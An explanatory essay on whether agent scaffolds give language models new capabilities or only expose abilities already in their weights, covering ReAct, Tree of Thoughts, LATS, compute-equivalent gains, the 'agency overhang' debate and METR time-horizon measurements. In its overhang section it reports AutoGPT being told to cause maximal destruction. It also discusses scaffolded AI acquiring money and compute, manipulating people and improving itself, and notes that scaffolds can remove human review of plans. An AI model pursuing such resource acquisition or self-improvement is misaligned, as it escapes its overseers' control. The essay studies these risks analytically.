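# Do Agent Scaffolds Add New Capability or Only Expose What the Weights Already Contain?

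## What a scaffold is and what it could mean to add a capability

A language model takes in text and returns text. Its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training, determine how it responds to any input. The model alone cannot open a file, run a program or return to a job an hour later. For that it needs software that builds its input, carries out the commands it outputs, records what has happened and determines when to call the model again. Engineers call this software a scaffold, or often a harness. A model and a scaffold that work through a multi-step task make up an agent.

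Researchers disagree about what the scaffold contributes. Some hold that it creates abilities the model lacks, so a model that is harmless by itself can become dangerous when someone adds the right software. Others hold that it only brings out what training already put into the weights. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, takes a middle position, attributing an agent's performance to the interaction of model and software.

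### A failing test, step by step

Suppose a function that averages a list of numbers divides by zero when the list is empty, so it fails an automatic test that expects the answer 0. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, gives the code for an agent of about 60 lines that could try to fix this bug.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing the standing instructions (put any command inside a marked block, and run the command "exit" to finish), followed by the task. The model returns a sentence or two of reasoning and, in a marked block, the command that runs the tests. This output is only text, so nothing has happened on the programmer's computer yet. A short parser in the scaffold extracts the command from the block and passes it to the shell, the part of an operating system that runs typed commands. The shell runs the tests and prints the failure,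 with the file and line where the division by zero occurred.

The scaffold now appends the model's reply and the shell's output to a running record and sends the whole record back to the model, because in this design the model retains nothing between calls. With the error message in its input, the model returns a command that prints the file. Over the next two calls, it returns a command that rewrites the faulty line and then the test command again. This time the tests pass, the scaffold adds the result to the record, and the model returns "exit". The scaffold matches that word and ends the loop. A command that hangs or a reply in the wrong format need not end the run early, because the scaffold adds the error message to the record and the model can respond to it on the next call.

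Commercial products work in much the same way. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request.

The standard form of the loop is ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At each step *t*, an ordinary agent has a context *c*ₜ, the history of its observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the whole of language. An action from *L* is a "thought". It changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation, but it joins the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought), and every later step can build on it. In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues left the weights of Google's PaLM-540B unchanged and put a handful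 of human-written examples of thought, action and observation into its prompt. For questions of fact, the model could take three actions: search for a Wikipedia page and receive its first five sentences, look up the next sentence that contains a given string, or finish with an answer. One version switched to reasoning alone if it had no answer after five or seven steps, depending on the task.

A loop of this kind with few tools and no imposed plan is a minimal scaffold. To compare models without differences between scaffolds affecting the result, SWE-bench, a project that tests how well AI systems repair real software, runs them in such a loop with only a shell. The core of the scaffold it uses is about 100 lines long, according to Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025).

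### The parts of a larger scaffold

Most scaffolds in commercial use have more parts. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list the usual ones in a forum post on how much scaffolds matter, and Guo and colleagues sort them by what each does while the agent runs.

Tools are the operations a model can request, such as a shell command, a file edit or a web search. The scaffold describes each tool in the prompt and carries out the model's requests. Context management selects the text that goes into each call. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once, and a long job will fill it. Codex replaces the record of a job with a shorter one once its length passes a threshold. Memory keeps material outside the window until the agent needs it again. *Scaffolded LLMs*, a forum essay on the risks of such systems, cites Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and writes small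 scripts to reuse later.

Planning prompts instruct the model to break the task into steps before it acts, or to revise the steps as results come in. Codex has a built-in tool for updating the plan. A scaffold can also call other models. SwiftSage, another system that *Scaffolded LLMs* describes, gives simple decisions to a small model and harder ones to a larger, more expensive one. A scaffold can also put the same question to the model many times and keep the most common answer, or one that passes some check. Yao and colleagues used voting, with 21 samples per question, as a baseline for ReAct. Guo and colleagues add a layer of checks and permissions, which includes running tests, limiting what a command can access, and requiring a person to approve risky steps.

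A planning prompt only adds a few words to the model's input, while a search engine gives the model facts that its weights may not contain. Whether a scaffold adds capability or exposes it therefore probably depends on the kind of scaffold.

### What "the model can do it" means

Whether a model can fix a failing test depends on what we let it use. If it must respond immediately without seeing the file, it can only guess. Given the file, it may produce the right line at once, or only after a long chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text that a model writes and then reads back before it answers. Given a shell, it can find the file and check the repair. In the broadest sense, a model can fix the test if it would succeed with the best scaffold that anyone will ever build. No failure today can refute that claim, because the scaffold may not exist yet.

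Some of the dispute over scaffolds comes from switching between these meanings of "can". If "can" means "can in one response", nearly every useful scaffold adds capability. But no scaffold adds any if it means "can with the best scaffold anyone will build", because anything the system achieves then counts by definition as something the model could already do. Both conclusions follow from the definition chosen, so no experiment could support or refute either.

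One remedy is to define capability as what an AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, as *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) does. This makes claims easy to check. But a new scaffold means a new protocol, so the definition leaves open whether the ability was there before the scaffold was added.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability that a model solves a given problem within a fixed computing budget. If the probability is practically zero, the problem is out of reach. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, the model has the capability. The model solves problems between these two levels only occasionally. A scaffold can raise the success rate on such a problem above the threshold by running the model many times, without giving it any new skill, but repetition doesn't help if a single attempt never succeeds.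 For example, if each attempt has an independent one-in-twenty chance of success, the chance that at least one of 60 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent, and a test suite can pick out the attempt that worked.

Whether a scaffold adds a capability can also depend on whether capabilities are defined by behaviour or by internal mechanism. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes both definitions. Under the behavioural definition, a model has a capability over a set of inputs if it reliably behaves as the desired function would on those inputs. Under the mechanistic definition, it has the capability if some circuit inside it computes the function, even if that circuit is rarely active. If a scaffold rewords requests so that a dormant circuit activates, the system gains a behavioural capability on the original requests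 that the model lacked, but no new mechanistic capability, because the model already contained the circuit.

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to AI with the example of a child who fails a psychological test because she misunderstands the wording of the question. Likewise, a model that fails with one prompt might succeed with another, whereas a prompt that draws out an ability can show that the ability exists, as *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) points out. Even then, one correct answer may not be enough, because the model may have memorised that example.

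In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue that, roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, under which, across a range of questions, the model's output succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at X. Their behavioural test for "trying" is that the output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when only the phrasing changes. If a model is told to answer 57 to everything and is then asked for 23 + 34, its correct answer is no evidence that it is adding, because it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34.

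Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its weights and architecture, and they count everything else as background conditions, including the procedure that picks each next word. On this view, a scaffold is like the lighting in a room where an expert examines a vase for signs of forgery. The expert may need good light to succeed, but the light does not create the expertise. This favours the view that scaffolds expose capability the model already has. But Harding and Sharadin also regard the boundary between model and background conditions as largely a matter of convention. Where software chains model calls together in complex ways, they would treat it as a change to the architecture that creates a new model. They do not specify how complex the chaining must be.

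Tools also complicate the definition. A model that only passes numbers to a calculator will return the right product for every pair, change its answer when the numbers change, and keep it when only the phrasing changes. It passes the test for multiplication even though the calculator did the multiplying. To avoid that result, we have to decide beforehand which outputs belong to the model and which to the tool, and that is close to the question in dispute.

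### Elicited, composed and imported gains

An elicited gain is an improvement that the underlying model (the trained model without its scaffold) could have produced alone with a good prompt. The classic example comes from the instruction to "think step by step". *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) reports that this instruction can lead a model to perform well on whole categories of mathematics and reasoning problems that it would otherwise fail. If a scaffold adds the instruction to every question, the resulting gain is elicited, because a user could get it by typing the same words.

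In a composed gain, the model can do every step, but only the scaffold joins the steps into a solution. *Scaffolded LLMs* mentions an extreme case in a footnote, where a language model acts as a NOR gate, a component that outputs 1 when both its inputs are 0 and outputs 0 otherwise. A language model can easily do this, and any logical circuit can be built from NOR gates alone. Feeding the same signal to both inputs gives NOT, and combining NOT and NOR gives AND and OR. A scaffold that wired enough model calls together this way could multiply enormous numbers, though very slowly, using a model that had learned nothing about multiplication.

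An imported gain comes from something outside the weights, such as a search engine, a calculator or an external checker. ReAct, for example, lets a frozen model search Wikipedia and use the retrieved text to answer a question about a person or event that never appeared in its training data. Prompting alone cannot do this. Guo and colleagues similarly write that prompting improves how people pose a task but does not reliably supply knowledge the model lacks.

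A scaffold can expose one ability and add another in the same system. In the circuit of NOR gates, the scaffold exposes the model's ability to act as a gate and adds the ability to multiply, which exists only in the wiring. Replacing the model shows where each ability comes from. The circuit still multiplies, and does so far faster, when ordinary electronic gates replace the model calls. But the gain from the "step by step" prompt disappears when the model behind it has learned no arithmetic.

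Most real agents mix the three, and the repair of the averaging function is typical. The weights supplied the knowledge of what a division by zero means and how to guard against it. The programmer's computer supplied the contents of the file and the test results, and the loop carried each result forward to the next call. Neither the scaffold nor the model could have fixed the file alone.

### Capability and agency

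Capability is what a system can do, and agency is the persistent pursuit of a goal with little supervision. The two often grow together, but a system can have much of one and little of the other. A model that answers a hard question in a single response and then stops has great capability and almost no agency. Yao and colleagues observed the opposite problem in ReAct, which sometimes persisted without getting anything done because it kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.

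A scaffold can therefore add agency without adding a new skill. Suppose the loop that repaired the averaging function lost its exit command and got a standing instruction to keep every test in the project passing. It could not fix any bug that it couldn't fix before, but it would now keep fixing bugs without anyone requesting each repair.

Guo and colleagues count a system as an agent if it pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, acting and adjusting to the results. This excludes single calls to a model and fixed scripts. *Scaffolded LLMs* is stricter about where the behaviour comes from. A language agent must have a scaffold that makes agent-like behaviour possible, and it must use that scaffold to behave like an agent. A system that has the scaffold but doesn't behave this way is a "broken" agent. The essay also warns that a system could pursue goals without using the scaffold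 its designers built for that purpose, or by using it in ways they did not intend.

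## The case that wrapping a model creates dangerous agency

Some writers on AI risk think the apparent safety of a model that answers hard questions and then stops is fragile, because agency is easy to add and someone other than the model's developer can add it. Their argument took shape in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, when hobbyists put the model into scaffolds such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, where it wrote its own next prompts.

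### The agency overhang

*The Agency Overhang*, a forum post from that spring, defines agency as the ability to make and carry out complex plans, such as running a software company or a programme of cancer research. By this definition, agency is a capability, and a loop that only keeps a model running does not supply it.

The post starts from an imbalance in GPT-4, which already outperformed people at several kinds of mental work that they do quickly but was poor at making and carrying out long plans. The overhang is this surplus of ability over agency. Developers might close the gap through training, perhaps very suddenly, or within weeks or months by building a scaffold that splits planning into smaller jobs, such as writing to a memory or judging whether the last action worked. According to the post, the risks "don't depend on exactly how the agentic-capabilities gap gets closed".

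Scaffolds get special attention because almost anyone can build one, with little computing power and possibly no new idea in machine learning. Most 2023 scaffolds worked with any underlying model, so a scaffold that failed with one model could run again with its successor. Within a day of AutoGPT's release, somebody had told it to cause as much destruction and suffering as possible. A model that programs well could also write better scaffolds for itself, and so improve without an expensive training run. People had already tried this with AutoGPT, although according to the post, the models of the time programmed too badly for it to be much use.

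A developer who tests a model without a scaffold therefore cannot conclude that it is safe. GPT-5, then unreleased, might pose little risk by itself, but "GPT-5 plugged into a powerful agent-scaffold might show dangerous capabilities". A system that could plan well and already exceeded people in other ways would be much better at acquiring money and computing power, manipulating large groups and improving itself. The post's remedy is to stop training more powerful models, since each one widens the gap, and to study agency slowly in weak models such as GPT-3.

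### Planners on call

*LLMs as a Planning Overhang* (Larks, 2024) points out that a language model need not become an agent itself to contribute to dangerous agency. People who worried about AI used to expect the first goal-seeking systems to plan badly and understand little of the world. Such systems would have little influence, and researchers would have time to learn from their mistakes. But language models have become good at planning and forecasting without pursuing goals of their own. The first competent goal-seeking agent could consult them, so the period of harmless, clumsy agents might never come.

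Larks argues that some safety research could improve agents' abilities more than people's. Suppose better tools for understanding a model's internal workings also improve its planning from slightly below human level to slightly above. An agent with no planning ability of its own gains all of that improvement, while people gain only the part above human level because they could already plan that well themselves.

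### Why tools turn into agents

Neither argument matters much if people are content to leave AI as a tool, which Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2011 that they should do. He described a tool as something that calculates which action would best achieve a result and shows the answer to the user, as Google Maps does with a route. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky was reassured that programmers can easily separate the two steps, but this is also a reason for worry, because they can then turn a tool into an agent by changing only the second step, for example by adding a parser that passes a model's commands to a shell.

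In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that there will be constant pressure to turn tool AIs into agents. The economic part of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process speeds up when only some of its steps do. If a person's approvals take up a share *h* of the total time, then making every other step instantaneous speeds up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a human can at most double its speed while that wait remains. People also introduce errors. In chess matches between teams of humans and computers, the human partner at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

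Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it learns when not to act. It should be better wherever acting helps it learn. For instance, a clinical trial that adjusts its sampling as results arrive can reach an answer with far fewer patients than one with a fixed design. Gwern acknowledges that the first argument allows for a tie. The evidence that acting helps agents learn comes mainly from systems trained by trial and error, not from scaffolds around a finished model.

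The commercial prediction has held up. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it. But it attributes much of the change to training, since models tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. This supports the forecast of more agents and suggests that the wrapper contributes less to their agency.

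### A large jump with fixed weights

The best-known early evidence that software alone could greatly improve a model's performance came from an arithmetic puzzle. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers, using each once, to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6, 4 × 6 = 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard examples. With a chain of thought, the model solved 4 per cent. About 60 per cent of its attempts had failed after the first equation, and it had no way to go back.

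Tree of Thoughts used a scaffold to prompt GPT-4 for several possible first equations in the Game of 24. For each one, it prompted the model three times to rate whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It kept the five most promising candidates and repeated the procedure for the second and third equations. The success rate rose to 74 per cent with no change to the weights.

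Some of that jump came from extra computation. The search used about 5,500 tokens (fragments of words) per puzzle, nearly as many as 100 separate chains of thought. When Yao and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 100 chains was correct, the chains solved 49 per cent. So GPT-4 could solve about half the puzzles without the search, given repeated attempts and someone to pick out the right answer. But the search must also have solved at least 25 puzzles that none of the 100 chains did. This is a composed gain, since GPT-4 proposed every equation and judged every position, while the scaffold kept the record and dropped the bad branches.

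The result also depended heavily on the model. The same method raised the older GPT-3.5's score from 3 per cent to only 19. With GPT-4 proposing the equations and GPT-3.5 judging them, the score was 64 per cent, but with the roles reversed it was 31. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in openly available models. A strong proposer scored 33.7 per cent with the search, against 3.5 per cent with simpler methods, while a weak one gained nothing from it. The smaller models often copied the worked examples in the prompt when they had to merge their three equations into one.

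Better software could still get more out of the same weak model. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-3.5 solved 8 per cent of Game of 24 puzzles with a chain of thought, 20 per cent with Tree of Thoughts and 44 per cent with LATS, which was published five months after Tree of Thoughts. Anyone who had treated the Tree of Thoughts score as GPT-3.5's limit would have underestimated the model by more than half. This result illustrates the overhang argument on a small scale, but the puzzle is a poor stand-in for running a company. Four numbers allow only 1,536 combinations of order and operation, ignoring brackets, and Chen and colleagues generated all the solutions with an ordinary program.

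### Measuring gains in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts improvements of this kind into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, so that they can be compared across tests. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation *C* scores *p* on a test, and a technique applied after training raises its score to *p\**. Let *C′* be the computation needed to train a model that scores *p\** without the technique, assuming that both training runs use their computation as efficiently as possible. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the technique raises the score on that test as much as training with five times as much compute would.

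Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running experiments. They looked for cases where a small model using the technique beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's gives a lower bound on the gain from the technique.

Their main figure for a scaffold comes from LATS on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. LATS asks the model for five candidate programs at a time, runs each against tests that the model itself wrote, and feeds the results into the next round, for up to eight rounds. To choose which candidate *s* to develop further, it picks the one with the highest value of

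*V*(*s*) + *w* √(ln *N*(*p*) / *N*(*s*)),

where *V*(*s*) is the candidate's estimated value, *N*(*s*) is the number of times the search has visited it, *N*(*p*) is the number of visits to the candidate from which it descends, and *w* is a constant. The second term is large for candidates that the search has neglected, so the formula balances promising lines against untried ones.

GPT-3.5 solved 46.9 per cent of the problems with a chain of thought and 83.8 per cent with LATS, while GPT-4 without LATS solved 80.1 per cent. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5, so LATS improved GPT-3.5 by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would. LATS uses about 80 times as much computation for each problem, because it runs eight rounds of five candidates and calls the model twice for each candidate.

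| Technique | What changes | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The prompt | Above 9 on many tests | About 10 times |
| LATS | The scaffold | Above 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |
| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | The weights and the tools | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | Unchanged |
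| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | A second model | Above 26 on a mathematics test | About 200 times |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Epoch AI, a research group that took part in the study, puts the typical range at 5 to 30 in its summary. Any further training a technique required usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training run. Davidson and colleagues therefore warn that rules aimed only at large training runs would miss such improvements, and that testing a model for dangerous abilities gives only a lower bound on what it may do later.

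This supports the claim that large improvements can be cheap. It is much weaker evidence about scaffolds in particular, because many of the highest figures come from techniques that retrain the model. Davidson and colleagues had too little data to estimate a gain for Tree of Thoughts. They give a second figure for LATS, about 400 on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, but call it very uncertain because it extrapolates from two data points. In that experiment, Zhou and colleagues also told the system whether each answer it submitted was correct, which a real user could not do. Even on HumanEval, part of the gain came from outside the model, because running the candidate programs revealed errors that the model had missed.

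The measure also fails where the claim that scaffolds add capability looks strongest. A bare model cannot operate laboratory equipment or play Minecraft however much computation goes into training it, so *C′* does not exist. A high figure may only show that extra training does little for a particular test, or that a technique's inventors chose tests that favored it. The models are also old, and Davidson and colleagues already found smaller gains from chain of thought with newer models than with the ones in their main table. Developers have since trained models to produce long chains of reasoning without any search software. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a model without this training still did worse than one with it, even when the untrained model used the same number of tokens to sample many answers and the most common one was taken.

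### What the argument needs from the scaffold

The overhang argument's claim about speed is more convincing if scaffolds release ability that models already have, even though the argument seems to need scaffolds that create it. *The Agency Overhang* says models have "lots of latent planning ability" that scaffolds can draw out. If that ability is already in the weights, a short program could release it within days. Otherwise the scaffold would have to supply the planning, and someone would first have to write a good general planner, which AI researchers have been working on since the 1950s.

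The warning about testing holds on both views, but it is more serious if scaffolds add ability. A test of the bare model misses whatever a scaffold would expose or add. If scaffolds only expose ability, the weights limit what any later scaffold could reveal, and testers can build the best scaffolds they can to find it. Testers may still fall well short of that limit, as GPT-3.5's scores on the Game of 24 show. If scaffolds add ability, the weights set no such limit, and no test of a model could rule out danger from software that nobody has written yet.

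The argument about self-improving scaffolds is the part of the case that most clearly depends on scaffolds adding new capability. If a scaffold only exposes abilities the model already has, the model will gain less and less from rewriting it as it approaches the limit set by its weights. After that, only a new model or a new outside resource can improve the system further.

In Larks's argument, by contrast, the language model need only supply plans that it can already write, but there must also be a separate agent with goals of its own. If that agent is just a loop around the same language model, the planning overhang becomes the agency overhang again. Gwern's economic argument requires only that agency is useful and that somebody can add it. The further claim, that agents will be more intelligent than tools, does depend on the scaffold adding something new, since an agent that acts on the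 world brings back information that the tool never had.

A scaffold can remove a safeguard even if it adds no capability. Karnofsky's tool was safe largely because a person read each recommendation before acting on it. Once software carries out the recommendations, a bad plan that the model could already write without the scaffold goes ahead without anyone reading it.

### Building agents early

Some safety researchers agree that an overhang would be dangerous and conclude that people should build agents sooner. If companies spend billions on larger models and only millions on scaffolds, a small investment in scaffolds later could raise performance abruptly. Working on agents today uses up the easy improvements while the models are still weak. One rough guess from 2023 is that speeding up AI by a day now, through better agents, would slow it by half a day later. A day gained later may be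 worth more than a day lost now, because researchers will have real failures to study and governments tend to respond to abilities they can see. If it is worth twice as much, the trade only breaks even, so the case for deliberately speeding up agents is weak even on its supporters' numbers. The argument better supports publishing what agents can do, which also makes surprises less likely.

The same researchers argue that good scaffolds make AI safer at any given level of ability, because the underlying model can be weaker, and so less able to deceive anyone, and because much of the planning happens in text that people can read. Critics reply that developers will get better results by training models on long tasks from start to finish, which would move the planning back into the weights.

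Larks tentatively suggests speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planners. *The Agency Overhang* argues the opposite: "Rushing to build agents would just make us less safe." A scaffold written for one model usually works with the next, which complicates both views. If people build good scaffolds early, they will see agency grow gradually and are less likely to be surprised by a sudden jump. But each stronger model could then become an agent on the day of its release, before anyone outside the company has time to study it.

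## The case that a scaffold is only as good as its model

An old scaffold usually performs better with a newer model, which suggests that performance depends mostly on the model. On this view, a scaffold can keep a model running for longer, but the weights determine how far it gets. The argument grew out of the failures of early agents, which planned poorly and accumulated small mistakes over long jobs. Agents now often finish software tasks that take people a day or more, so the argument can no longer rely on those failures.

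### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the steps are independent and mistakes go uncorrected, the task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.99, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The half-life, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to half, is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69 steps. At *p* = 0.999, the model has the same 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps.

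Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this reasoning to single tokens in a 2023 talk. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He concluded that fixing this in models that write one token at a time would require a major redesign. A scaffold seems to make the problem worse, since a loop of 1,000 steps gives the model 1,000 chances to fail.

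The same formula also gives grounds for optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves it for *H*, the task length at which a model succeeds with probability *s*, and gets *H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

| Chance of getting one step right | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | None |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
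| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising the accuracy of each step, *p*, from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one point to a score on single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Each doubling of task length takes a smaller improvement than the last. To keep an even chance of finishing the whole task, *p* must rise from 0.5 to 0.71 when the task grows from one step to two, but only from 0.958 to 0.979 when it grows from 16 steps to 32. Scores on short tests can therefore level off while the length of feasible tasks keeps growing.

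To find out what *p* depends on, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still having made no errors by turn 15. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones from the same family. Every model followed the same procedure, so the difference came from the weights.

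Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so *p* was not constant. When Sinha and colleagues corrected every earlier answer in the record, the largest models they tried were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the more new errors the models made, and using a larger model did not help. This is probably because models are trained to continue text in the most probable way, so they continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. A ReAct loop appends every reply to the record, which exposes the model to its own earlier mistakes.

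Two things stopped the decline. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in the record were all wrong or all right. Removing old turns from the prompt also helped models without this training. The training changes the weights, but removing old turns is ordinary context management, so a scaffold can raise *p* too.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six without writing out its reasoning. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. Addition is unusually easy to do in one turn because a model can in theory sum many numbers in parallel, but no scaffold contributed to these scores.

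### A half-life for agents

Real jobs don't divide into equal steps, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures their length by how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to agents. Fixing a bug in a molecular simulation's input files took people 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data between formats took 56, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took 8 hours. A curve fitted to an agent's results gives its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks the agent is expected to complete half the time. Human time is used here as a measure of difficulty, and the agent may finish much faster. In March 2025 the horizon of the best models was about 50 minutes, and it had doubled roughly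 every seven months since 2019.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. The probability of finishing a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the 50 per cent horizon. Doubling the length squares the probability, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of finishing two days' work. Under this assumption, the 80 per cent horizon should also be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times as long as the 50 per cent one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was 0.25, which is close, given how noisy the data are.

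Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts about 6 per cent success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded on more than 20 per cent. Perhaps people are better at correcting their mistakes, though Ord also allowed that the difference might come from averaging people of different ability.

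### Plans that did not work

A scaffold that tells a model to plan first can only use the plans that the model writes. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested language models' plans on puzzles like Blocksworld, in which the solver must find moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. A program checked whether each plan worked. In 2023, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues reported that GPT-4, the best model they tried, found a working plan only about 12 per cent of the time on average. It did far worse on Blocksworld when they gave the objects and actions unrelated names, which left the logic of the puzzle unchanged. They inferred that the model was mostly recalling familiar plans. Kambhampati argued that language models could still help with planning if separate software checked their proposals.

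AutoGPT repeatedly exposed this weakness by prompting GPT-4 in a loop to divide a goal into tasks, choose the next one and judge its own progress. Users soon reported runs in which it repeated the same search, lost track of finished work or kept adding subtasks. On GAIA, a set of questions from late 2023 that require browsing and reading files, AutoGPT answered almost none of the medium-difficulty questions, slightly fewer than GPT-4 answered without tools.

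These results no longer describe the best models. In 2024 Kambhampati's group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, and it solved 98 per cent of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 53 per cent of the renamed ones, though only about a quarter of a harder set that needed at least 20 moves. A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard competition problems as LAMA, a conventional planning program. Renaming still hurt every language model they tested, but less than it had hurt earlier ones. The models wrote these plans in response to a prompt, without a scaffold to search for plans or check them. The improvement therefore came from training, which favors the broader view.

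Some of what looked like bad planning was bad execution. In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models collapse on puzzles once the solution gets long enough. Sinha and colleagues replied that the models must have known the correct plan, because they followed it for many steps before making a mistake.

Models plan less well when their plans cannot be checked automatically. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), included work of this kind. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A scaffold that prompts a model to make a plan will help little if the model cannot tell which project is worth doing.

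### Where the assumptions fail

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord withdrew his claim that agents fail at a constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, *S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ), in which the risk of failure per minute is constant if *k* = 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. He estimated *k* at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The difference from a constant rate matters most on long tasks. On a task ten times as long as its 50 per cent horizon, an agent with a constant rate succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time, while one with *k* = 0.6 succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. Newer models had much the same *k* as older ones, but improved because their risk was lower throughout the task.

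But the risk may only appear to fall. If half the tasks of every length carry a low risk per minute and half carry a high one, almost all the successes on long tasks will come from the low-risk half. The average risk will then appear to fall with length even though it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that neither Hamilton's type of curve nor METR's can rule out a risk that rises during a task, however good the data. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In METR's older data, they suggest a rising risk for five leading models, but only under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

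*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise reports that risk accelerates over long runs. It gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42 per cent success over eight steps, whereas a constant 0.61 per step would give only 2 per cent (0.61⁸). A mixture of very reliable and very unreliable cases could produce both figures, but then the average would be a poor guide to any single case.

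Repeated runs also count against independence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. That range includes its 50 per cent horizon. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, all six would agree on only about 3 per cent of tasks. So GPT-5 mostly failed these tasks because something about the particular task was beyond the agent, not because of bad luck somewhere in a long chain of steps. Running the same agent again would not have helped.

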